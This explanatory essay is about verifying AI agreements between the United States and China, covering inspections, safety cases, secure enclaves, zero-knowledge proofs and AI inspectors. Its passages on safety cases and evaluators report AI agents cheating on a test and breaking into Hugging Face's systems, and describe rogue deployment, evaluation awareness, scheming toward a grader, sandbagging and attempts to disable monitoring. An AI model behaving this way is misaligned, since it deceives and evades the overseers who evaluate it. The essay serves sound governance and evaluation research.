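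Syria was an obvious case for a challenge inspection. After a chemical attack in Douma in April 2018, a US-led coalition bombed sites that it linked to Syria's chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection first. Governments may hesitate to request one because an inspection that found nothing would make a guilty country look innocent. The power to request inspections can deter cheating even if it goes unused, though nobody can measure how much.

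MIRI's version is weaker, partly because of the American and Chinese vetoes. A country would also have to accept no more than 20 inspections a year, unless the Executive Council changed the limit, and the inspectors would need its approval. Twenty inspections might be enough to check suspicious data centres, but they would do little to help find small research groups. Research inspections would also be harder to interpret than chemical ones, because chemical weapons leave equipment and residues behind, while forbidden AI research may leave little except files on ordinary computers.

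### How confident could a rival be?

A country has a fairly good chance of verifying that another country's established organisations have stopped this research. Inspectors know which organisations these are, employees would risk their careers by breaking the ban, and most of the large-scale work runs on chips that would be under inspection. Auditors and signed statements could be in place quickly, and automated reviews might follow after a few years of development. A rival country could then be reasonably confident that a declared company was not doing major forbidden research, as long as the company's own government wanted the ban to work. Otherwise, the company's best people and methods could move into a secret project.

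Nobody could verify that every rogue researcher had stopped. This may not matter very much as long as frontier AI takes thousands of chips, because laws would deter most people and the rest would struggle to use what they discovered. Some would probably reveal themselves by publishing their results. It would matter more if a new kind of AI needed only ordinary computers, because a few people could develop it without doing anything that an inspector would notice. None of the 28 mechanisms offers a reliable defence against this. Good AI research assistants would also make small groups more dangerous, especially if the assistants ran on home computers.

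Verification of a research ban would probably fail against a covert state project. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies might expose the project, and that risk would force it to stay small and choose its staff carefully. If inspectors had found nearly all the world's chips, a rival could be fairly confident for a few years that nobody was using secret discoveries to train a much larger model. But it could not be confident that the research had stopped, and that doubt would give it a reason to start its own secret project.

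## Why does approving the next AI system require sharing secrets?

Under any agreement that lets AI advance, someone has to check that each new system is safe, and the evidence includes the methods used to build it. A government that suspects its rival of secret research won't want to show that rival any methods the research could use, which is a serious obstacle to such an agreement.

Within one country, the problem of sharing secrets is manageable. A regulator that builds no AI could review each company's safety case, much as aviation officials certify aircraft. Carlsmith thinks this could work even when a safety case contains secret training methods, because the regulator could choose neutral staff and stop them from passing information to competitors. The companies would not have to merge or show each other their methods, though they might gain too much influence over the regulator.

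### The same request between rivals

Suppose the United States and China have agreed to approve new systems jointly, and an American company has a model that can do most of an AI researcher's job. The United States asks the joint body for permission to use it widely, and argues in its safety case that the model won't deceive the people who supervise it. The evaluators reply that good behaviour in tests isn't enough, and ask how the company trained the model, what it rewarded and what happened when something went wrong.

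Some of those evaluators are Chinese, and others might secretly work for China. The American government could prosecute one of its own officials for selling a company's secrets, but it could do nothing to a Chinese official who went home and described a training method from memory. Carlsmith expects the United States to assume that anything it showed the body would leak immediately, and China would assume the same when it applied for approval.

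A leak would help any covert project that lacked the American methods. Suppose these methods make training three times as efficient, and that efficiency otherwise improves sixfold a year. A covert project with a tenth of the computing power used for the American model would need about 1.9 years to match it without the leaked methods and 1.3 years with them, a saving of about seven months. If a ban on research had slowed the yearly gain to 1.2-fold, the same leak would save six years. Each leak would therefore do more to shorten the life of an agreement that suppressed research effectively.

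Every later approval would carry the same risk, because a covert project could wait for the joint body to examine each new system and then copy the latest methods without doing much research. If a system's weights (the numbers it learned in training) leaked, the project could skip training and run a copy on far fewer chips than training requires.

Even if nobody leaked anything, fear of a leak could lead the United States to leave its best methods out of the safety case. The evaluators would then have to reject the system or approve it on weak evidence. The United States might instead decide that applying was not worth the risk and use the system in secret.

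Sharing safety research can expose methods too, but Carlsmith thinks that problem is more manageable. If each side could get its own safety case approved, it wouldn't have to share all its safety research.

### What a safety case contains

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows what evidence a safety case might need. METR asked whether AI agents inside four companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them very hard to shut down. In a safety case for a stronger system, a developer could argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that it wouldn't try, or that the developer would stop it.

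Inability to cause harm is the easiest safety argument to test, because evaluators can give the model dangerous tasks and see whether it fails. But this argument weakens as AI improves, and it probably wouldn't apply to a system that could do most AI research. The developer of such a system would instead have to show that the model has acceptable goals or that its safeguards would work.

Evidence about a model's goals reveals more, because a model that behaves well may have good goals or may have learned to hide bad ones. To tell which, evaluators would examine its training and its private reasoning. Evidence about safeguards is also sensitive, because a description of how a company monitors its models and protects its computers would help a foreign intelligence agency break in and steal the weights.

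| Evidence | What evaluators could learn | What a rival could learn | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the finished model | What it can do and how it behaves in tests | Its strengths and weaknesses, and answers that could train another model | Low to moderate |
| Reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working through a problem | Whether it planned to cheat or deceive | Examples for teaching another model to reason | Moderate, higher in bulk |
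| Versions saved during training | When bad behaviour appeared, and whether later training hid it | How each stage of training changed the model | Moderate to high |
| Training data and tasks | What behaviour the developer rewarded | Much of the training recipe | High |
| Training code | Whether the developer trained the model as it claims | The methods themselves | Very high |
| Weights | What happens inside the model | A working copy | Very high |
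| Records of monitoring and security | Whether staff would catch a misbehaving model | How to break in | High |
| Staff interviews | How staff responded to warning signs | Unwritten know-how, including which ideas failed | Varies with the questions |

New training methods are harder to protect than model weights, even though the weights are the most valuable single item. Nobody can memorise a terabyte of numbers, and guards can search people for hard drives, but a good evaluator who has understood a new training method will remember it.

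### What companies have shown outsiders

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly got the first kind of evidence. In 2025, OpenAI let them use early and final versions of GPT-5 over the internet, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The deepest access any listed evaluator got was to versions without the usual safety filters or without training to refuse harmful requests.

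METR got more access for its report in early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR their most capable internal models, with the raw reasoning traces, and a wide range of unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. In return, the companies could remove non-public information about themselves from the report, or withdraw without anyone announcing it. METR says it set a fairly high bar for challenging these removals, partly because it depends on good relations with the companies.

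An outside evaluator could keep its test questions secret if the developer gave it the model's unencrypted weights. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) cites a technical report whose thirty authors, some of them from Google, knew of no developer that had done this with a frontier model.

Someone approving a company's next AI model would need to know whether training encouraged behaviour such as cheating, but outside investigators can miss this. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how the agents had communicated, but the terms they had agreed with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI's own analysis, which the investigators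 could not check, found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training had then reinforced it, according to MINT Research.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants full investigations in which outsiders can run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they could also remove parts of the data and see how the model's behaviour changed, which would mean training models with the developer's own methods. This access would give them most of the evidence in the table.

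### Models that recognise tests

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a finished model is not enough. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Many risks depend on the company's own procedures. And models may recognise that someone is testing them, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

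A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Evaluators can make tests more realistic, but a more capable model may also be better at telling them apart from ordinary use. A good test result therefore becomes weaker evidence of safety as models improve, and evaluators have to rely more on information about the model's training and inner workings, which is what developers most want to keep secret.

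Apollo, which specialises in testing for hidden goals, expects signs of scheming (a model covertly working against its developer) to appear partway through training and then disappear from view before the final version. In a July 2026 study, it tested versions of an OpenAI model saved at different stages of training. In one scenario, a late version did what would please the system grading it, against its developer's wishes, 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version. These figures can't show how a released model would behave, because they come from a single scenario and a training run that included no safety training. Comparing the versions does show that evaluators can learn things from a series that a single version would not reveal.

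Developers can miss problems too. MINT Research reports that Anthropic checked the training tasks for one of its 2026 models and admitted that it "did not catch every problematic environment in time to avoid training on it". An evaluator who saw only the finished model would have had even less chance of finding the problematic tasks.

### Evaluators inside the companies

To close this gap, Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's. The evaluators could observe training, talk to staff and examine how each company builds and uses its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that evaluators test each safety claim a developer makes and publish their findings, which is close to what reviewers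 of a safety case would do.

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started to receive this kind of access. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this material and publish their conclusions.

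Secrecy caused trouble even between two American companies and the evaluators they had chosen. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies also worried that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. Proposed precautions included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Another source told Reuters that the information evaluators need to judge a model's risk can include what companies regard as crucial secrets, which leads to arguments and deletions.

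Anthropic disputed part of this account. It said it let evaluators it had already worked with control their own methods and conclusions and decide what to publish, though it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information from reports but not to approve them as a whole.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of evaluators but judged that the agreements gave them less than the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised.

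These arrangements are only a few months old and may improve. But the companies chose these evaluators, can sue them and answer to the same government. A company would have far more reason to worry about an official from a rival state, and even if it agreed to give that official access, the company's own government would probably forbid much of it.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

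Arms control has had this problem for a century. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states keep paying for arms races, even when an agreement would leave both sides better off, because of what inspections reveal. Enough inspections would resolve each side's fear that the other will cheat, but they would also show the inspecting side other things it could use in a war or an arms race.

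They model a state that might arm secretly and a rival that monitors it. The first state has no reason to cheat if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that cheating succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that monitors notice an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded, and S is the largest reward the deal can offer for compliance. G is how much better off the cheat would be after succeeding than after being punished, k is what the state gives up to make an attempt, and δ makes future gains count for less than present ones. The left side is the state's expected loss from cheating, and the right side is its expected gain. If cheating is quick and valuable, τ has to be high, so the monitors need to see a lot.

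The monitored state also needs to limit what inspectors see, because beyond some level of openness its rival would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the agreement. A deal with inspections is possible only if the openness needed to deter cheating is no more than the monitored state can safely allow. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

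The main example is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The inspectors wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question staff from the office that had hidden the weapons programmes and also ran his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American leaders took his resistance as evidence that he had weapons, and invaded in 2003.

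Arms agreements have succeeded where the trade-off between verification and secrecy was mild or where states could avoid it. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could easily count in the shipyards. They failed to limit armies and air forces, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how weak its defences were. In the 1980s, the United States dropped its demand for "anytime, anywhere" inspections of Soviet missile sites because it realised that it could not accept them itself. The two sides agreed to narrower inspections instead.

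AI has most of the features that make the trade-off severe. Covert work can be small, it looks much like civilian work, and success could be extremely valuable, so rivals would demand a lot of access. Harack and colleagues call the trade-off the central political challenge for some AI agreements. However, private companies build most frontier AI, and Coe and Vaynman expect inspections of civilian firms to be safer than inspections of military bases. This advantage is smaller because governments regard those companies' methods as strategic assets.

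Approving an AI system also differs from the cases in the theory because the secret in a safety case is often the evidence itself. Evaluators can't judge whether a training method produces honest models without learning a good deal about the method. In Iraq, the secrets that mattered to Saddam were merely in the same buildings as the evidence inspectors wanted.

Iraq knew whether it had weapons, so inspectors with enough access would eventually have found out, but an AI developer may not know whether its own model is safe. American and Chinese experts might still disagree about that after the developer had shared all its secrets. Coe and Vaynman's result that a deal is always possible without a trade-off between transparency and security therefore doesn't apply to approving AI systems.

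An applicant that fears losing control of its own system wants the evaluators to find any fault, so it has a reason to cooperate that a state hiding weapons lacks. This makes agreement easier, but only if the applicant takes the danger seriously. An applicant already convinced that its system is safe would mainly see the risk of a leak.

### Halting without approvals

An agreement that only stopped AI development would avoid much of this problem. Inspectors would have to confirm that nobody was training a stronger system, and a company can show that its chips are off without explaining how its best model works. MIRI's draft treaty would still let foreign inspectors read code for medium-sized training runs and place auditors in some companies. But that code could use only methods on an approved list, so inspectors should learn little new from it.

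Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the 1920s and 1930s. The great powers could have banned all motor vehicles, civilian and military. Inspectors would then not have had to tell a transport plane from a bomber. A broad ban is easier to check because nobody has to judge what a machine is for, but this one would have meant giving up cars and lorries.

A halt on AI would mean giving up the benefits of stronger systems, even of systems that could be shown to be safe. Safety researchers would have to work with existing models, and might not learn whether their methods work on more capable ones.

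If the parties ever meant to end the halt, it would only postpone the problem. Some advocates would lift a halt once scientists broadly agreed that it was safe to continue. Before Chinese scientists could agree that an American system was safe, someone would have to show them the evidence.

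## Can a rival's AI system be judged safe without seeing its secrets?

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. If two countries agree to dismantle warheads, each wants to know that the other's are real, but neither will let the other learn how its warheads work. American and Russian treaties have avoided the problem by limiting deployed weapons, which inspectors can count by looking at missile silos, submarines and bombers. An agreement that covered warheads in storage would need a way to check the warheads themselves.

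### Checking a warhead without learning its design

One solution is an information barrier. A machine measures the radiation from a warhead, analyses the data automatically and shows a green or red light, so the inspector never sees the measurements. But as *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) points out, this moves the problem from the warhead to the machine. The machine still collects secret data, so the owner has to make sure that it can't pass the data on, and the inspector has to make sure that the owner hasn't rigged it to show green for a fake warhead.

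The machine also needs a standard for what counts as a warhead. It can check for agreed properties, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, but then the owner knows exactly how much plutonium it could remove and still pass the test. Or it can compare the object with a template, a warhead that both sides already accept as genuine.

In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way to make this comparison without collecting secret data. They borrowed the zero-knowledge proof, a method from cryptography for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

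They illustrate it with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to show Bob that both hold the same number of marbles, without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same large random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that she has been honest. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair. If the two buckets end up with the same number, the bags must have held the same number. Bob doesn't know how many marbles were already in those buckets, so he learns almost nothing about how many the bags held.

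The warhead test uses neutrons instead of marbles. A beam of neutrons passes through the object and leaves bubbles in detectors behind it. Some parts of a warhead block more neutrons than others, so the pattern of bubbles would reveal the design. To prevent this, the owner first secretly loads the detectors with the negative of the template's pattern. If the object matches the template, the two patterns add up to the same total everywhere, as if nothing had been in the way, and the inspector sees a blank image.

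An owner might try to cheat by loading the detectors with a negative that matches a fake. To guard against this, the owner has to prepare several sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which to use on the template and which on the object under test. A cheat would have about an even chance of escaping detection in the first round, but Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 95% after five rounds. Cheating can also reveal secrets, because a mismatch leaves a partial image of the object.

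*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), the fuller version of the proposal, relied on calculations. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes a physical test of the method on aluminium and steel cubes hidden under a hood. The researchers could tell the original arrangement from altered ones, and a correct match revealed nothing about the cubes. Researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy have since developed a related method, so the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for AI, both have experts who understand the idea.

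The main gap is confirming that the first template is genuine. Inspectors could pick a warhead from a missile in active service, since its owner would be unlikely to have armed the missile with a fake. But *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) treats how to establish a genuine template as an open question.

### Why AI is harder to judge

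Confirming that two items are identical is much easier for AI models than for warheads. Rivals could compare the models' hashes, which are short codes computed from the weights. They would not need a neutron beam or any knowledge of the weights.

But a match is only useful if somebody already knows that one of the copies is safe. A more capable system submitted for approval differs from every approved system, so inspectors would have to go back to looking for agreed properties. Researchers don't know which measurable properties would show that a very capable AI is safe. The developer would also know what the inspectors were looking for, and could train its model to score well without making it any safer.

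A rival that receives a good test result would want to establish three things:

- **Authenticity.** Someone ran the stated test on the stated model and reported the true score.
- **Identity.** The model in use is the model that took the test.
- **Safety.** A model that passes the test is safe enough for the step its developer wants to take.

The methods that researchers have proposed help much more with authenticity and identity than with safety.

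### Testing inside secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory, called a secure enclave, whose contents even the computer's operator can't read. The processor then signs a statement identifying the program it ran. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions for AI chips. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes Nvidia's as the most mature.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a working system for a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other. The developer sends its encrypted model to the enclave, and the auditor sends its encrypted test. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and produces a single score. To show that the score is authentic, the enclave signs it together with hashes of the model and the test, and a public log stores the record. People later use the model through another enclave,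 which checks the model's identity and shuts down if its hash doesn't match the one in the log.

The team tried it on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with eight billion parameters, using 500 questions from each of three standard tests. Processing 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary AI chip. The enclave was also about 110 times slower. Most of the gap arose from the enclave's use of general-purpose processors, and Schnabl and colleagues think AI chips with built-in security could reduce the overhead to about fivefold.

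They also had to compress the model to make it fit. The compressed version scored 51% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 59% for the original, though compression doesn't explain the whole difference. The system can prove that a compressed model came from a particular original, but not that the two are equally safe. Frontier models are much bigger than Llama-3.1-8B and need many chips at once, which the enclaves on Nvidia's H100 chips did not support when the team wrote its paper.

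Both sides would also have to trust the company that made the hardware. In the prototype this was Amazon. China probably wouldn't accept Amazon's signature, and the United States would be just as suspicious of Huawei's. The two governments could run every test on both countries' hardware, so that each could believe the result from the chips it trusted. But a spy could use a flaw in either enclave to steal the model, so running the test twice would put the secrets at greater risk.

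Flaws are common in security technologies of this kind. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in Intel's and AMD's versions during 2024. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official certification. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that existing AI chips could keep out a well-resourced state.

### A building that both sides guard

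Rivals could put the chips in a building that both countries secure, instead of relying on the chips to keep secrets. Under the arrangement Baker and colleagues describe, the country checking the model supplies and protects the computers, so it knows that they run the test correctly. The developer's country controls everything that leaves the building. It searches the operators for storage devices, watches what appears on their screens, and may put the cluster inside a metal enclosure to block radio signals. The neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose for re-running training jobs could also serve as a test site.

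This approach seems more promising for rivals than a secure chip, because people can inspect walls and doors much more easily than a processor with billions of transistors. The tests can also run on ordinary AI chips at close to full speed. But somebody has to build the facility first, and the developer's country would still have to bring its most valuable model into a room full of its rival's computers.

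Test results could leak secrets. If each test reports only a pass or a fail, a thousand tests reveal at most 1,000 bits. This is a negligible share of the eight trillion bits in a terabyte of weights, but it is enough to encode a sentence of about 125 characters, which might be long enough for a good hint about a training method. A developer would have reason to worry if the building held training code as well as a finished model.

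To prevent such leaks, the developer could read the test program in advance to check that it only runs the model and doesn't inspect the weights. But if the developer also read the test questions, it could train the model to answer them. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping the questions secret while limiting how much the program can report, which is a reasonable compromise for simple tests.

Some of this technology is already in use. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software. Microsoft sells access to AI models in secure enclaves with a public record of which versions it has approved, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). These projects show that the basic method works between organisations with little reason to attack each other, but a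 test between the United States and China would be far more demanding.

### Proving a test result with cryptography

A developer could also prove a test result mathematically. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, apply a digital zero-knowledge proof to language models:

1. The auditor decides what to measure and which scores would be acceptable.
2. The developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights, so that it can't swap them later.
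3. The auditor then chooses the texts for the test.
4. The developer runs the model on those texts and sends the auditor the score, along with a proof that the committed model produced it.

The auditor chooses the texts last so that the developer can't train the model on them. A nuclear inspector similarly waits until the owner has loaded the detectors before deciding where each set goes. The auditor has to trust the mathematics and the software that checks the proof, but not the developer's chips.

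Liang and colleagues estimate that producing the proof for a test of 512 tokens, roughly a page of text, would take 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof takes less than half a second. The commitment takes longer, a little over two minutes per billion parameters, but the developer has to make it only once. At that rate, the commitment for a model with a trillion parameters would take about a day and a half on a single chip.

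These times look surprisingly practical, but they are sums of separate measurements of each type of calculation, made with artificial inputs. The team hasn't yet reported a complete proof for a real frontier model. The auditor must also know the model's design, which developers often keep secret.

The method works best for tests that score a fixed text, such as how likely the model is to refuse a dangerous request. Proving what a model does over a long task would take much more work. *DiFR* (2025) cites an extrapolation that zkLLM, an earlier system, would need about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model, plus 23 days for the commitments. An AI agent might produce far more text than that in an afternoon. *NanoZK* (2026) would save time by letting different machines prove different layers of a model at once.

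Developers can get much faster proofs by giving up some secrecy. zkLLM takes 388 seconds to prove a calculation by Llama-2-7B, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The paper's own method takes milliseconds, but each proof includes some of the model's weights. This might be fine when a customer wants to confirm that a company is running the promised model, but a rival could collect more of the weights with every check.

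Nobody can yet prove in this way how a developer trained a frontier model. Liang and colleagues report that an earlier system, Kaizen, took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image-recognition network with ten million parameters. Frontier models are thousands of times larger and train for many thousands of steps. Secure hardware might eventually do better. Baker and colleagues suggest that chips could sign certificates showing which code and data produced a model, and developers have already released a limited, open-source version of this. A rival could use such a certificate to check that the developer had described the training truthfully, but someone would still have to judge whether that kind of training was safe.

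### AI inspectors that return a verdict

A fixed test can't follow up on a suspicious answer. Human evaluators can ask another question or look at how the model was reasoning, but they remember what they learn. An AI inspector might be able to investigate just as flexibly and then have its memory erased.

Such an inspector would work inside the guarded building, where it could read the training code and data, question the model and examine its private reasoning. It would send out only a verdict, perhaps with a level of confidence. Scher describes a similar system for finding banned research. Judging safety would be harder, because the inspector could recognise a new training algorithm in the code, but a hidden goal might not show up in anything it reads. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* proposes a modest version for grant applications, in which outsiders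 could check which AI had judged an application without having access to the AI.

Scher and Thiergart think that a mutually trusted AI evaluator could verify complex properties without revealing secrets, but only if the technology develops favourably. The evaluator would need to be very good at safety research, and the developer must not be able to fool it, for instance by hiding instructions for it in a code comment. It also could not have hidden goals of its own. The proposal looks circular, because showing that an AI has no hidden goals is the problem the evaluator is supposed to solve.

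This problem has two partial solutions. The first is to use an inspector that is less capable than the system under review, and therefore less dangerous and better understood, though it might miss problems that a more capable inspector would find. The second is to let each rival choose its own inspector. China, for example, could bring a Chinese AI into the guarded building to examine an American model, and the United States could rely on the building's security to keep that AI from sending out anything but its verdict. Only China would need to believe that the inspector was competent and honest.

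If a Chinese inspector gave only a verdict, an American company whose model failed would want to know why, and might suspect the inspector of trying to slow it down. The inspector could give the company a full explanation and give China only the verdict. But the explanation would reveal something about the inspector's methods, which the company could use to prepare its next model for inspection.

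### Erasing what the inspector has learned

The developer's country would also want proof that the AI inspector had not kept what it read. Proving that somebody has deleted every copy of a file is very hard, so it is better to make sure that no copy gets out. Each session in Schnabl and colleagues' enclave starts with blank memory and has no permanent storage. In a guarded building, the developer's country could also destroy every drive after each inspection.

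Erasing everything would also destroy evidence. If an approved system later caused an accident, both countries would want to know what the inspector had seen and why it had approved the system. They could keep hashes of the files, so that investigators could later check whether the developer had given them the same files. The developer could still refuse to hand the files over, but a refusal would look suspicious.

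Human evaluators can't be made to forget what they have seen, and restricting where they later work and travel might not stop them from talking. The most sensitive evidence should therefore go to machines, or to people the developer's country already trusts.

### Choosing the people

However good the technology is, people will have to decide which tests to run and what the results mean. There are at least three ways to choose these people.

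The governments in an agreement could hire evaluators from neutral countries, who would have less reason to favour either side. But very few people understand frontier AI, and many of them have worked for American or Chinese companies. Either government could also bribe a neutral evaluator. Baker and colleagues raise a similar concern about bribery inside a guarded building, and note that developers already run this risk with their own data centre staff. But every additional person who knows a secret increases the risk. Neutral evaluators seem best suited to running the shared building and refereeing disputes about the tests, which they could do without reading training code.

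The rivals could instead have an American and a Chinese expert examine each system together. Neither country would have to trust a third party, and arms control offers a precedent, since host-country escorts have long accompanied nuclear inspectors at all times. But an escort can't stop an inspector from remembering a training method, and the pair might never agree, especially if one government wanted to delay the other's system. The countries could fix the passing scores in advance and let the pair see only the finished model and its test results. This would reduce the risk of leaks and deadlock, but the pair would know too little to judge the model's goals.

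The third option is for each country to judge its own systems while the other checks the process. American officials would read the full safety case for an American model, including its secrets. China would see a commitment to the model and the evidence, the rules the officials followed, and a record of their decisions. It could then pick some of the reported tests at random to be rerun in the shared building. The American officials would not know in advance which tests China would choose, so inventing a result would be a serious risk.

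Few people would trust a government to be strict with a system that might put it ahead of its rival. Its officials could run every test honestly and still interpret weak evidence too generously. The best reply is that a government that takes the danger seriously has its own reasons to be strict, and a record of past decisions would show whether its officials had ever rejected a system. This option is still probably the most realistic of the three, because the most valuable secrets never have to leave the country that owns them.

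### A good score may not mean a safe system

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that even if rivals could verify an evaluation score perfectly, they would still need a separate argument that it measures what they think it does. Scher and Thiergart say the science of AI evaluation is at an early stage, so important properties may remain impossible to verify even if engineers solve every problem of security and identity.

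Secrecy makes it harder to detect a model that deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous skills. Evaluators with access to the model can look for signs of this in its reasoning or retrain it to try harder. A rival that receives only a score can't do either, so it can't tell a model that is unable to design a weapon from one that is hiding the ability.

Proving that the weights haven't changed has limits too. The same model can be much more dangerous if its developer gives it internet access, better tools or a thousand copies of itself to work with. A rival would have to confirm how the developer was using the model as well as which model it was. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside one closely monitored data centre, but a government could still run a different model elsewhere.

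A bad result is much easier to interpret than a good one. If an authentic test shows that a model will help build a biological weapon or try to disable its monitoring, both countries have a good reason to stop the model, and neither needs to know how the developer trained it. Confidential testing could therefore support rejecting a system much better than it could support approving one.

### What rivals could check now

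With the tools available in late 2026, rivals could check some parts of a safety case without seeing the secrets behind it:

| Part of the safety case | What a rival could check now | What it could not check |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on agreed tests | Authentic scores for small models or models that are already public | Scores for a secret frontier model, without a serious risk of theft |
| Model in use | Whether a small declared service runs the tested weights | Whether the government uses another model in secret |
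| Inability to cause harm | Whether the model fails at set tasks | Whether it failed on purpose or would succeed with better tools |
| Training history | The developer's description of it | Whether the stated code and data produced the model |
| Goals | How the model behaves in agreed scenarios | Whether it behaves well because it has good goals |
| Safeguards | Written rules and records of decisions | Whether the safeguards would stop a very capable model |

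A shared, guarded building could let rivals test secret frontier models, but it would have to be built first. The United States and China could start practising much sooner with models that anyone can download. Leaking these models would do no harm, and each side could try to cheat the testing system to find its weaknesses.

Authentic scores on a wide range of tests might be enough to approve a system that lacks the skills to do serious harm, as long as evaluators had good reason to think the scores reflected its full ability. For a system that could do most of an AI researcher's job, evaluators would also need evidence about its training and goals, which no existing method lets a rival check confidentially. The rival would have to rely on the other government's judgement, refuse approval, or ask to see the training methods.

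## Would it be better for rivals to share their algorithms with each other?

Giving up secrecy is another way to deal with this problem. Under Plan A, American and Chinese developers would publish nearly all their AI research, so anyone, including evaluators, could read the evidence behind a safety case. The AI Futures Project calls this total research transparency. In an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, lists it as one of the plan's four principles, along with buying time, spreading AI widely and keeping the process reversible.

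### What everyone could see

The group considers three conditions essential to any version of the plan. The American and Chinese governments must each be able to see how the other uses its chips, without relying on trust. Model weights must be secure even against theft by a state. The public must keep its access to frontier models, since people learn far more from using a model than from reading about it. The group prefers to meet these conditions by publishing algorithms, though none of them requires it.

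Companies would keep their data centres but separate inference from research. Inference centres would run approved models for customers, while research centres would handle training and experiments, with several companies' machines on each campus. American and Chinese auditors, helped by monitoring devices, would make sure every company at the research centres logged its activities.

| Information | Who could see it | How soon |
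|---|---|---|
| How companies use the research chips | Auditors from both governments | As the work happens |
| Code, experiments, and the prompts and reasoning traces of AI researchers | People inside the campus, and anyone outside who asks | At once inside, almost at once outside |
| Everything that enters or leaves the campus | Everyone, in a public database | Almost at once |
| Weights, the model's internal calculations, some training data and settings | Nobody directly, including the company's own staff | Never |

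Members of the public could have an AI search the logs and write a report. They could also buy computing time on the campus and run the same experiments as company researchers, even on partly trained models.

The main delay would come from a limit on outgoing data of about one megabyte a second, meant to stop anyone from smuggling out the weights. People would bid for space on the connection. At that rate, a terabyte of weights, about the size of the best openly available models, could still leave in 12 days. Astral Codex Ten says stealing the weights over the network would take decades, but that would require a much slower connection or a model hundreds of times larger. The scheme would depend heavily on people noticing stolen weights hidden in the public copies.

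### Why its authors prefer openness

The group supports sharing mainly because it worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects. Officials who have to decide whether a new method is too dangerous can now get up-to-date advice only from the companies they regulate. If the research were public, academics and competitors could find mistakes in a safety case, and many more people could do alignment research on the latest models.

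Ajeya Cotra, who ran the process behind METR's risk report, writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that outsiders miss a lot without this openness. METR had to work out its argument in advance and justify each question to the companies. It could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that people can't read, but it couldn't ask a company to describe its training in detail. For months only a few people at METR could discuss all the answers, and when others joined in, they raised many points that the team hadn't considered. A friend of Cotra's compared the process to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners if they knew of any unlocked doors.

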